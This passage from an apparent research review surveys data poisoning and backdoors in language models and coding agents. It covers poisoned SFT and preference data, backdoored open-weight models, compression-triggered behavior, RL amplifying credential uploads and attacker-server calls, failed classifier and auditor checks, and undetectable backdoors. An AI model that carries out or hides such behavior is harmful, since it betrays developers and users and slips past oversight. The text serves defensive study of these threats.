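Developers use much less data for fine-tuning than for pretraining and usually check it more carefully, so fewer people can tamper with it. The most likely attackers are contractors who write examples and people who publish datasets. An attacker with this access needs few examples. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size they tried.

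The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the learning rate. Attacking GPT-3.5-turbo took 20 examples at one learning rate and 90 at a rate one-sixteenth as high. Souly and colleagues also fitted curves to their fine-tuning results. In these curves, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, but the researchers caution that other formulas would fit about as well.

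An outsider can influence a model by tampering with public datasets used to train it. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists collections of worked reasoning that developers download from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The most popular one listed gets about 76,000 downloads a month. The paper's attack changes the reasoning in some of the examples but not the questions or the correct final answers. It can affect a model's answers on subjects that the dataset does not cover. In one case, altered reasoning about organic chemistry made a model recommend a particular product when users asked about online privacy.

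The attack succeeded on more than 70% of the targeted questions in some settings. The models' scores on three reasoning benchmarks also rose by 10–15%, so a developer who judged the dataset by those benchmarks would want to keep it. Checking the final answers finds nothing wrong, and a filter for improbable text did not catch the attack either. Language models that graded the reasoning detected it, but only by also rejecting many clean examples. The experiments covered models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the planted behaviors included insecure code.

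An SFT model often becomes the reference for the next training stage, so its poison can interact with that stage. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this interaction in Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They poisoned SFT data so that a trigger phrase would make the model comply with harmful requests. Changing 90 refusal examples (2% of the total) produced an attack success rate above 90%. They then used the poisoned model as both the starting checkpoint and the reference for either DPO or PPO.

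The success rate fell to nearly zero if the later data was clean, but the two attacks reinforced each other if that data was poisoned too. The table shows results for DPO on the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B.

| Poisoned SFT refusals | Poisoned DPO pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe the second and third rows as equal budgets, but the percentages are of different datasets, so they may not represent equal numbers of examples.

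The interaction was stronger with PPO. Poisoning the SFT model alone, or 5% of the reward model's preference data alone, had almost no effect. When both were poisoned, the attack succeeded on the larger models but not on Qwen3 1.7B.

The closed-form solution suggests why. Poisoning the SFT data raises the reference's log-odds of harm, poisoning the reward raises the reward advantage of harmful actions, and the two effects add up. As an invented example, suppose the log-odds would be −8 without an attack, which is a probability of 0.03%, and each attack adds 5. Either attack alone gives a probability of 4.7%, and both together give 88%. Two weak attacks can combine to produce a sharp jump that a developer would miss by testing each stage separately.

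This experiment comes closer than most to isolating the effect of a poisoned reference, because it varies the reference and the reward separately. It also casts some doubt on how much the poisoned reward contributed in Rando and Tramèr's main experiments, which also used poisoned SFT data. However, Rando and Tramèr also reported success with clean SFT data, and they used different models. Sanderson and colleagues' design still does not show whether the planted behavior came through the penalty or the starting weights. When a clean DPO stage came between SFT and PPO, the poisoned reward model could no longer revive the behavior, which suggests that the behavior must still be present when the reward is corrupted.

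### Models offered for others to build on

Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor applied further pretraining, a short SFT phase and large-scale reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Another example is WebRL, a method that turns Meta's Llama models into agents that use websites. There is no suggestion that either starting model was poisoned, but any reference policy taken from such a process derives from weights that another organization produced.

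A dishonest supplier can train the harmful behavior in directly and test it before release, rather than hide poison among billions of clean documents and hope that it survives a filter. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, describes a cybersecurity researcher who poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), security researchers at Microsoft, discuss in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

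Zhan and colleagues ran an experiment that is nearly the same as the running example. They trained coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters to upload a file of credentials to an attacker's server whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. They assumed that the attacker knows what kind of agent the developer is building but cannot see the developer's data. Then, acting as the developer, they fine-tuned each model on thousands of successful, harmless coding sessions.

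| Model size | Success rate at release | After clean SFT | After clean SFT, reinforced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 21% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 74% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 37% |

The last column shows the rates when the attacker did extra work before release to make the backdoor durable. Each rate comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the smaller ones are imprecise. None of the models uploaded the file on 100 matching inputs without the trigger. Later reinforcement learning changed the rates only slightly in this test.

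Clean SFT weakens the attack, but ε starts so high that it remains large even after a big reduction. If the company used the 30-billion-parameter model after SFT as its reference, ε on triggered inputs would be about 7%, nearly four times the 1.8% threshold for β = 0.1.

The main limit on this route is that the attacker needs a model people want. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of the tasks on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, while the poisoned release solved 6.7%. A developer who compared the download's score with the original's published score would have noticed the drop. The smaller models can't be compared this way because their clean versions solved none of the tasks. A more careful attacker could probably avoid much of this damage, since other poisoning experiments have left benchmark scores almost unchanged.

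### Weights that change behavior when compressed

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Rounding the weights maps many full-precision models to the same compressed one, so a model that behaves well and a model that behaves badly can have the same compressed version. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) used this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* to build language models that are safe at full precision and harmful after compression.

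In Egashira and colleagues' main test, the harmful behavior was writing insecure code. The table shows the share of code completions without the security flaws they tested for. The ranges cover three common compression methods.

| Model | Original | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5–26.6% |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8–7.2% |
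| StarCoder-7b | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7–19.3% |
| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9–22.2% |

In three of the four cases, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original until someone compressed it. At full precision, these three models are not poisoned references for these tasks by the definition used here, because each has a lower ε than the original. Compressing them produces different policies, which are poisoned even without a trigger in the prompt.

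The attacker needs the same access as any other publisher of models, plus a good guess about how users will compress the model. Egashira and colleagues targeted three compression methods that people commonly run on their own machines, and made each model turn harmful under all three. Later work suggests that the attacker may not have to guess the exact method. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) studies how such backdoors carry over from one compression method to another, and concludes that checks on the original weights do not certify the deployed model. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes the problem as a supply-chain threat.

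We can only infer how this affects regularized optimization. Storing a frozen reference beside the policy takes a lot of memory. *Aryabhata 2* dropped the KL penalty for that reason, but another developer might compress the reference instead. The policy would then start from harmless weights, but the penalty would pull it toward the compressed reference, which is harmful. If the developer compresses only the finished policy, the attack may fail, because training changes the weights and can change how they round.

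### Whether anyone has done it

No public report appears to confirm that an adversary has poisoned the weights of a model that a developer then used as a reference policy. The closest recent case involves malicious model files. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), researchers at malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five models rigged to infect the computers of people who ran them. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by late November 2026. Three of the five contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

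The attack in these models was in the chat template, a small script that prepares each prompt for the model, so the attackers did not have to train the networks. Two of the files also had malware attached after the weights. A developer who loaded only the weights and supplied a different template would have avoided the attack, which is not possible with a learned backdoor. The case still shows that attackers already use model-sharing sites to reach coding agents, and that people download the models those attackers publish.

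The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because poisoning can be hard to detect. A scan for malicious files can find a suspicious script but not a learned behavior, which isn't stored as a separate piece of code. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues pretrained scored within one percentage point of the clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a developer who had downloaded one would have had little reason to investigate.

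## What later training does to a planted behavior

Developers rarely deploy a downloaded model unchanged. The company with the coding agent would probably fine-tune the model on records of its engineers' work and then run reinforcement learning on its own tasks. It might hope that this clean training removes anything an adversary planted. In experiments, the planted behavior sometimes weakens, sometimes barely changes, and sometimes grows from a rate too low to notice until the model does it nearly every time.

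The closed-form solution adds Δr/β to the reference's log-odds for a behavior that earns Δr more reward. As a rough guide, then, a behavior that raises the reward should grow, one that lowers it should fade, and one that makes no difference should stay the same. Lai and colleagues expect the same pattern from reinforcement learning in general. But this reasoning covers only situations that come up in training. If the trigger never appears there, no reward or penalty applies directly to the planted behavior, and it changes only as a side effect of what the model learns elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, so clean examples without the trigger can affect the behavior only indirectly.

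### Erosion under clean fine-tuning

Clean SFT eroded the behavior that Zhan and colleagues planted in coding models, which was to upload a file of credentials. It cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Another 3,100 updates on the same coding sessions lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20% to 17%. Switching to 4,871 unseen sessions, all failed attempts at a task, then lowered it to 2%. The new sessions differed in both content and outcome, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also can't tell when to stop training.

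Zhan and colleagues had each model pick its most probable token at every step. The upload may therefore have kept a substantial probability that an optimizer could exploit, even on triggered inputs where it did not appear.

It may seem odd that examples without the trigger weaken the backdoor at all. They do so because the same weights produce both the clean and the planted behavior. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the harmful command after the trigger. One small step of clean training with learning rate η changes it by approximately

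−η · (G_backdoor · G_clean),

where the two G's are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean training loss. If this inner product is negative, each step of clean training raises the backdoor loss and so weakens the backdoor.

Zhan and colleagues find that a backdoor's survival is affected by its initial strength and its gradient compatibility. Initial strength is the probability that the model gives the harmful command after the trigger, before clean training starts. Gradient compatibility measures whether a training step that improves clean performance also reinforces the backdoor. To test these factors, they made many variants of one poisoned model that differed mainly in one factor. Among variants with compatibility near zero, the weakest kept a success rate of 23% after clean SFT and the strongest kept up to 95%. Backdoors with greater compatibility also tended to survive better,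 though the pattern was less regular. The ordinary poisoned models had negative compatibility at all three sizes, which is consistent with the erosion. However, the analysis describes only the first small step, and both gradients change during training.

An attacker can measure both factors before releasing a model, so the erosion of an ordinary backdoor is weak evidence that a carefully prepared one will erode. The same holds for robots. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) poisoned models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, using an everyday object in the scene as the trigger. They scored each attack by how much the trigger reduced the robot's success at its task. After clean fine-tuning, an earlier attack scored 38.8% on average in simulation, and one prepared for persistence scored 91.0%. On a real robot arm, the scores were 36.6% and 79.8%.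 These scores are not directly comparable with how often a trigger produces one specific harmful command.

Clean training works best when it contradicts the planted behavior. Souly and colleagues used simulated alignment training of this kind to cut one backdoor to near zero. Clean training can also strengthen the behavior. In the agents that Hu and colleagues trained from poisoned web text, clean SFT made the harmful command far more common.

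### Survival when the trigger is absent

After SFT, Zhan and colleagues ran GRPO on 1,600 ordinary software tasks. A model received full reward for resolving the issue, partial reward for a patch that resembled the known solution, and no reward for failing to produce a patch. The table gives the attack success rates before and after this stage.

| Model size | Version of the backdoor | After clean SFT | After reinforcement learning |
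|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Prepared for persistence | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Prepared for persistence | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Prepared for persistence | 37% | 36% |

The training tasks were ordinary, so the trigger presumably never appeared, and the planted upload would not have helped resolve an issue anyway. The training was also gentle, with 150 updates at one-hundredth of the SFT learning rate. The flat rates therefore show only that this stage did not weaken the backdoor, not that a backdoor can withstand any amount of reinforcement learning.

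Some rates did rise. When the trigger appeared at the first possible place in a session, the ordinary backdoor's rate rose from 6% to 12% in the 30-billion-parameter model, which could easily be chance with only 100 test inputs. A rise from 51% to 70% in the 7-billion-parameter model is harder to attribute to chance, but it occurred in an earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's and the developer's data partly overlapped. Zhan and colleagues do not know what caused these increases or whether they would recur.

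Other pipelines gave similar results. After SFT, the largest agent that Hu and colleagues trained ran the planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of file-path prompts. The figure was 91.3% after DPO on safety preferences and 92.7% after GRPO on shell tasks. For the rare-string trigger, the figures at the same stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Zhan and colleagues report that in *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents on tool use and web browsing, GRPO improved the agents' ordinary work but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

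In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied the case where the attacker runs the reinforcement learning. They planted harmful tool calls in coding models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. When the agent read something containing the trigger, it deleted its working files, leaked the user's commands or opened the machine to an outsider. Planting this behavior through SFT made the models worse at programming. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, fell from 42.9% to 38.1%, which might put off users. They then ran GRPO briefly on ordinary tasks to try to restore the lost coding performance.

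After 12 updates, the smaller model's SWE-bench score had recovered to 40.9%, and the rate of the planted behavior, leaking commands, had risen from 94.8% to 96.2% on unfamiliar repositories. After 22 updates, the larger model's rate had slipped only from 84.1% to 83.8%, but its SWE-bench score stayed at about 47%, well short of the original 54.3%. Syros and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero because a penalty would have pulled the models back toward the damaged checkpoint. A planted behavior can therefore survive reinforcement learning without a reference policy, because it is in the starting weights. The runs were very short, though, and these models had learned from one poisoned session for every two clean ones. With one for every ten, the attack never worked on unfamiliar repositories.

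An older example is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), in which models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained a cue such as a certain year. Lai and colleagues report that the behavior survived SFT, RLHF and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior. According to Zhan and colleagues, insecure code became slightly more common in one configuration, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise or a side effect of improved ability.

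### Growth when the behavior earns reward

Unlike the planted behaviors in all these experiments, the one Lai and colleagues planted raised the reward. Their models sometimes called an attacker's server for the answer. The models did this in at most 0.2% of answers before the researchers ran GRPO on questions from public datasets in mathematics, database queries, medicine and other subjects. The questions, the reward and the training code were clean. The server looked up the correct answers in the same public datasets, so a call almost always earned full reward.

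By the end of training, the models called the server in 40–98% of their answers to training questions. The rate was 13–30% on questions from two datasets used in neither SFT nor reinforcement learning. In the version without a trigger, Qwen3-8B's rate on training questions stayed at zero for the first 144 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300. Its rate on the two unused datasets reached about 20% by step 600. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to climb as early as step 40 and reached about 98% on training questions and 13% on the unused datasets. Three further Haiku runs with different random seeds reached only 40–65% on training questions.

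In the versions with a trigger, the behavior grew mainly on questions that contained it. On unfamiliar questions with the trigger, the share on which Qwen3-8B called the server rose from about 1% to about 30% in 220 steps, and it never called the server without the trigger. Haiku reached about 73% with the trigger, but also called the server on about 7% of questions without it. When Lai and colleagues added two harder datasets to the training questions, the behavior carried over better to unfamiliar questions, so more varied training can make the problem worse.

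GRPO drives the growth by comparing answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes four answers, and only the one that called the server is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This is 1.73 for the answer with the call and −0.58 for each of the others, so the update makes calls more likely. If the model can answer the question unaided, all four answers are correct and a call has no advantage, so the habit grows on questions that are hard for the model.

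Lai and colleagues measured this advantage during the Qwen3-8B run. Answers that called the server began to outscore the rest around step 80, well before calls became common, and their average advantage peaked near 0.9 around step 175. The gap shrank after step 200, when most answers in each group already called the server. They take this order as evidence that the advantage caused the growth. The paper gives the call rate before step 144 as exactly zero, but some calls must have occurred by then for there to be an advantage to measure. At 64 answers per step, a rate of 0.1% would produce only about nine calls in 144 steps, which could easily appear as zero in an average.

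In another run, Lai and colleagues planted a stronger version of the habit, which began at about 2%, and tracked accuracy on the training questions.

| Training step | Answers that called the server | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.1% | 57.8% |
| 80 | 53.1% | 79.7% |
| 96 | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| 128 | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 144 | 96.9% | 96.9% |

Accuracy started at 44%. The training run looks extremely successful to the developer, but most of the gain comes from the attacker's server.

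Between steps 64 and 96, the odds of a call roughly tripled every 16 steps. At that pace, a behavior that began at 0.1% would take about 100 steps to reach one half and would stay below 1% for the first third of that time, so steady growth could look like a sudden jump. Early growth is probably slower than this, because many batches contain no call.

### The weaker seed and the threshold formula

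Lai and colleagues trained a second checkpoint on the same clean data with less poison and ran the same 600 steps of GRPO, and the planted behavior did not grow. The threshold formula helps explain why, although it seems at first to predict the opposite.

The penalty coefficient for Qwen3-8B is β = 0.04. If calls are always correct and unaided answers are correct 44% of the time, a call earns Δr = 0.56 more reward on average. Harm then becomes more likely than not once ε exceeds 1/(1 + exp(0.56/0.04)), or about 8 × 10⁻⁷. A reference that calls the server once in a thousand answers is more than a thousand times above this threshold. The optimal policy then calls the server in 99.9% of answers, which agrees well with the rates near 100% in training. Calling it in every answer adds a penalty of 6.9 nats, equivalent to 0.28 in reward, which is half of the reward gained.

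So the penalty cannot explain why the habit failed to grow, unless the weaker checkpoint called the server less than about once in a million answers. Sampling can explain it, because GRPO cannot reward a call that never occurs. The model writes 38,400 answers in 600 steps, and at a rate of one call in 100,000, there is only a 32% chance that any of them contains a call. In this setup, a poisoned checkpoint helps the attacker both as the reference, by lowering the penalty for the planted behavior, and as the starting point, by supplying the first samples for the training to reward.

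The calculation is approximate. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which enlarges reward differences and so makes the penalty weaker than it would be from β alone. The table that lists β = 0.04 also gives 240 steps for the run, while the text describes runs of 600, so the coefficient may not apply to all of them. Assuming two reward levels is safer here than it was for the coding agent. With 16 questions per step from a pool of about 10,000, the model sees each question about once and has little chance to learn its answer. Training therefore mostly changes how often the model calls the server instead of answering unaided, based on the average reward for each.

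Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that reinforcement learning of honest skills similarly depends on what a model already samples. Small language models that could carry out every step of a task separately did not improve under reinforcement learning if they never produced a complete solution. A little supervised training gave complete solutions some probability, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. Qu also describes work by Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that base models often catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions if each gets enough attempts at a problem. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent.

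Qu also cites contrary evidence from some experiments in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they had only used separately. If that extends to harmful behavior, an adversary might not need to plant the complete behavior, and measuring ε for the complete behavior would not reveal the risk. As future work, Lai and colleagues mention one such case in which the poisoned data would teach a model only that the server is useful, without showing it how to make a call.

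### Content that travels with a rewarded answer

The server's replies can also change the model. Lai and colleagues had the server attach a piece of insecure code to each correct answer, along with an instruction to copy it. The code earned no reward, but it was in the same output as the correct answer, so GRPO reinforced both. They then tested Qwen3-8B on 300 coding prompts from outside the training data and counted only the answers it wrote without calling the server.

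| Poisoned SFT examples | Insecure code at the start | Insecure code at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 80 | 4% | 26% |
| 100 | 6% | 52% |
| 300 | 6% | 72% |

Without poisoned examples, the model never called the server, so it never received the code. The effect was smaller in Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, a larger open model, where the rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points. The closed-form solution would predict no growth because it treats the insecure code as a behavior with no reward advantage. The insecure code became more common because the outputs that contained it were the ones that scored well.

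Claude Haiku 4.5 did not learn the product recommendation because it refused to copy it, writing, "That appears to be an attempt to get me to advertise a product." The recommendation never appeared in its outputs, so training could not reinforce it. Lai and colleagues credit Haiku's safety training and warn that it might not catch a subtler bias. Haiku still learned to send users' questions to the attacker's server, because a call for a correct answer doesn't look like something to refuse.

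### Detectors tried on the training transcripts

Lai and colleagues also checked whether existing tools would have detected the calls. They ran Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful text, on a 1% sample of the Haiku run (409 responses). It flagged 13 as unsafe, none of which was a call to the server. The classifier is meant to detect toxic or dangerous content, and the calls contain neither.

Lai and colleagues then used a Claude Haiku model as an auditor and refined its instructions several times. With the best version, it flagged 22 responses in a 1% sample, and only one of those was a real call, a precision of 4.5%. The auditor failed even though its final instructions explicitly listed requests to outside addresses as suspicious. The instructions also allowed tools that the task had provided, which may have led it to let calls through. The test was small, and the auditor was a small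 model standing in for a human reviewer. Lai and colleagues think a person looking for unusual tool calls would probably have caught them, and they leave open whether a purpose-built detector would work.

### The same amplification without an adversary

Reinforcement learning also amplifies ordinary habits from pretraining, and it is hard to predict which ones. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text that included up to three sets of worked problems, each in a distinct format. They then used reinforcement learning on school-level problems and tracked which format the models wrote in. Within the first pass through the problems, a model typically dropped all but one format.

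Training usually settled on the format in which the model was most accurate, but not always. In one case, 62% of the initial answers used one format and 28% used another, and training settled on the second, which was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining. The initial shares stayed about the same and the second format was still more accurate, but training settled on the first and overall accuracy fell. With a weak KL penalty, an optimizer that reached the exact solution would have chosen the more accurate format, so the result depended on the path that training took. The format it settled on also changed with model size, so a trial on a small model may not reveal what a larger one will amplify.

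The KL penalty made only a modest difference. Raising its coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some answers in another format, at about the same accuracy, and removing the penalty gave results similar to those at 0.001. The models were small and the planted behaviors harmless, but the findings suggest that at typical coefficients, the starting weights and the reward may matter more than the penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

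### One poisoned model in two roles

The main objection to using any of these studies as evidence about poisoned reference policies is that the starting weights, rather than the penalty, may have preserved the planted behavior. An experiment can't separate the two explanations when one poisoned model is both the starting checkpoint and the reference, as is usual in GRPO. Kerkoporta had no penalty, and the behavior survived anyway. Zhan and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, at which even 20 nats of divergence lowers the reward by only 0.02, so their results would probably have been much the same with any reference.

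In Lai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B runs, by contrast, the reference should matter, because β = 0.04. Suppose the reference is a clean copy of the model that would call the attacker's server once in a billion answers. Switching wholly to calls would then incur a penalty of 0.83, more than the 0.56 it gains in reward. The table gives the predictions for each combination of starting checkpoint and reference, assuming the poisoned model makes the call with probability 0.001. The last column gives the expected number of calls in 38,400 answers if the model learned nothing during training.

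| Starting checkpoint | Reference | Call rate at the exact optimum | Expected calls without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 99.9% | 38 |
| Poisoned | Clean | 0.1% | 38 |
| Clean | Poisoned | 99.9% | 0.00004 |
| Clean | Clean | 0.1% | 0.00004 |

Lai and colleagues ran the first and last combinations but not the two mixed ones. The last was the unpoisoned control in their insecure-code experiment, and in it the model never called the server. A test with a poisoned starting checkpoint and a clean reference would be informative and easy to add, since it needs only a copy of the model fine-tuned on the clean examples alone. If the habit still grew to nearly 100%, the starting weights would be the main cause, and the closed-form solution would be a poor guide to real training.

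Even a clean reference can restrain a behavior only in situations that come up during training, because the penalty compares the two models only on the prompts and outputs from that run. If the trigger never appears, the penalty does not reflect how differently the models would respond to it. Using a clean reference in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues or Hu and colleagues would therefore have had little direct effect on the planted commands.

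### A clean student and a poisoned target

With a clean starting checkpoint and a poisoned reference, the optimal policy would call the server almost every time, but the model would practically never sample a first call for the reward to reinforce. The model could then learn the behavior only from the penalty itself. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn a behavior from a KL term, using on-policy distillation, where the teacher is in effect the reference. The students were unmodified vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers had fine-tuned the teachers to refuse whenever an image contained a faint patch of texture. Some training images contained the patch, but none of the examples included an instruction to refuse.

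The students picked up the behavior abruptly once enough of the training images had the patch. After 400 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter student with a 13-billion-parameter teacher never refused if up to 10% of the training images had the patch. At 12.5%, it refused on 99.4% of test images with the patch and 1.4% of those without. All six pairs of models showed such a jump, at a threshold between about 2.5% and 12.5% of training images. Longer training generally lowered the threshold.

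Fu and colleagues explain the jump with a short derivation. Let p be the student's probability of refusing in some context and z the log-odds of refusing. If the student's relative preferences among refusals, and among other answers, stay fixed, gradient descent on the KL term pushes z upward with a force of

p(1 − p) · (h − z),

where h depends mainly on the teacher's log-odds of refusing. When p is tiny the push is tiny too, however strongly the teacher favors refusal. The amount of training needed to get started is roughly proportional to 1/(p₀(h − z₀)), where p₀ and z₀ are the starting values. As p rises the push grows, and the change becomes rapid.

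They also removed every refusal from the student outputs used in training. The students still learned to refuse on 78% to 99.7% of test images with the patch, so the teacher's probabilities alone were enough. In another test, one group of students kept learning from outputs written at the start, while another kept writing new ones. New outputs sped up the transfer but weren't essential. After 400 steps, the success rate was 0.4% for the first group and 74% for the second, but after 800 steps both were above 98%.

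This separates the starting model from the KL target and shows that a poisoned target can plant a behavior in a clean model. It is still not the experiment needed for the table, because the students were trained only on the KL term, with no reward. In reinforcement learning, the KL term is usually a weak penalty alongside a reward. Ordinary models also already refuse now and then, whereas a call to one particular server would start from a far lower probability. By the formula above, a starting probability a hundred times lower needs nearly a hundred times as much training.

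Fu and colleagues compared the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, so a student could learn about refusals that it never wrote. Their results barely changed when they used only the student's 10 most probable tokens. Many reinforcement learning programs instead estimate the divergence from the single token that the model sampled, so a planted behavior that the model never samples contributes nothing to the estimate.

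In a last experiment, the attacker controlled only the teacher, and the developer used clean public images for the distillation. Fu and colleagues trained the teacher to keep answering normally when an image contained a trigger, a faint texture over the whole picture, but to assign higher probability to the words that begin a refusal. A developer who checked only the teacher's answers would have had little reason to reject it. The student refused to answer for 73% of test images with the trigger and 5% of those without it. Fu and colleagues do not fully understand how the behavior transferred.

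## Whether a poisoned reference can be found by testing and inspection

A company that gets its reference policy from someone else can test the policy before using it. The simplest test is to run it many times and look for harm. If the policy leaks credentials with probability ε on each task, the chance of seeing no leak in n tasks is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−nε). A tester therefore needs about 3/ε tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak.

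Testing and inspection are more practical for some optimizers than for others, because an adversary can succeed with a far smaller ε against some than against others. In the table, the quantilizer's ε is the probability that determines all its actions, and the ε for each KL penalty is the threshold above which the optimal policy does harm more often than not.

| Optimizer | ε the adversary needs | Samples needed |
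|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.01 | 300 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1, Δr = 0.4 | 0.018 | 170 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1, Δr = 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 66,000 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04, Δr = 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10¹¹ |

Drawing a few hundred samples takes little compute, and drawing 66,000 is practical for short tasks. Drawing 2 × 10¹¹ would take more than six years at a thousand samples a second.

A clean test can be reassuring at one value of β and not at another. Suppose the company runs 10,000 tasks and sees no leak, so it can be 95% confident that ε is below 0.0003. Under that bound, with the original rewards of 0.6 and 1, the optimal policy leaks at most 1.6% of the time at β = 0.1 but could leak up to 87% of the time at β = 0.04.

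The tester also has to recognize harmful behavior when it appears, and the automated checks that Lai and colleagues tried mostly failed to flag calls to the attacker's server.

### Unknown triggers

A trigger makes sampling ineffective even when ε is large. If the reference leaks in half of the tasks that contain the trigger, five such tasks have a 97% chance of exposing it. But a tester who doesn't know the trigger can find it only by chance. If it appears in one ordinary task in a million, the tester needs about six million tasks. If it is an arbitrary phrase of four tokens, it may never appear, since a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ such phrases.

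The search is somewhat easier than that number suggests, because an inexact trigger can also work. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) poisoned several models with a five-token trigger, then tried fragments of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger produced the behavior about half the time. Other models needed more of the phrase, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by size.

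### Scoring known outputs

A tester who knows what the harmful output would look like can compute its probability directly, by multiplying its token probabilities, instead of waiting for the model to produce it. Suppose a harmful command has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.3. The command's probability is then about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Computing this takes one pass through the model, while seeing the command once by sampling would take about 3 × 10¹⁰ tries on average. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use the same calculation to compare an output's probability under several models, which can expose even a message hidden in innocent-looking text.

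An agent usually writes reasoning before it acts, and the probability of the command depends on that reasoning. The tester can have the model write several hundred samples of this reasoning, compute the command's probability after each, and take the average. The average estimates the leak rate even if the model never leaks during the test, though it can miss a leak that is likely only after a few unusual pieces of reasoning.

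Direct scoring gives a lower bound on ε, because the harmful set contains many commands and the tester scores only some of them. The company could score the start of any command that uploads the credentials file, but it can't score a call to an attacker's server without knowing the address or what such a call would look like. Scoring can measure a small ε in situations the tester has thought of, but it doesn't help with an unknown trigger.

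### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Cryptography can make a trigger impossible to find in practice. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the first proofs of this, for classifiers, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their setting, a dishonest supplier trains a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the supplier get any answer from the classifier by slightly changing any input.

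Their most general construction uses digital signatures, which are made with a private key and checked with a public key. The supplier adds a signature check to the network that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. When the signature is valid, the check overrides the network's normal answer. Nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature, so no efficient test can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

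This works for any classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check but could not find an input that sets it off. A coding agent with such a backdoor would have an ordinary ε on every input the company could construct and a very high ε on inputs the supplier signed.

Goldwasser and colleagues also hid backdoors from defenders who see all the weights, but only in networks with one hidden layer of random features. The supplier follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. These come from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction, and adding that direction to an input flips the network's answer. A defender would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard to notice the tampering.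 A version for another kind of network relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a sparse pattern in random data.

| Construction | Models covered | What the defender sees | Assumptions for undetectability |
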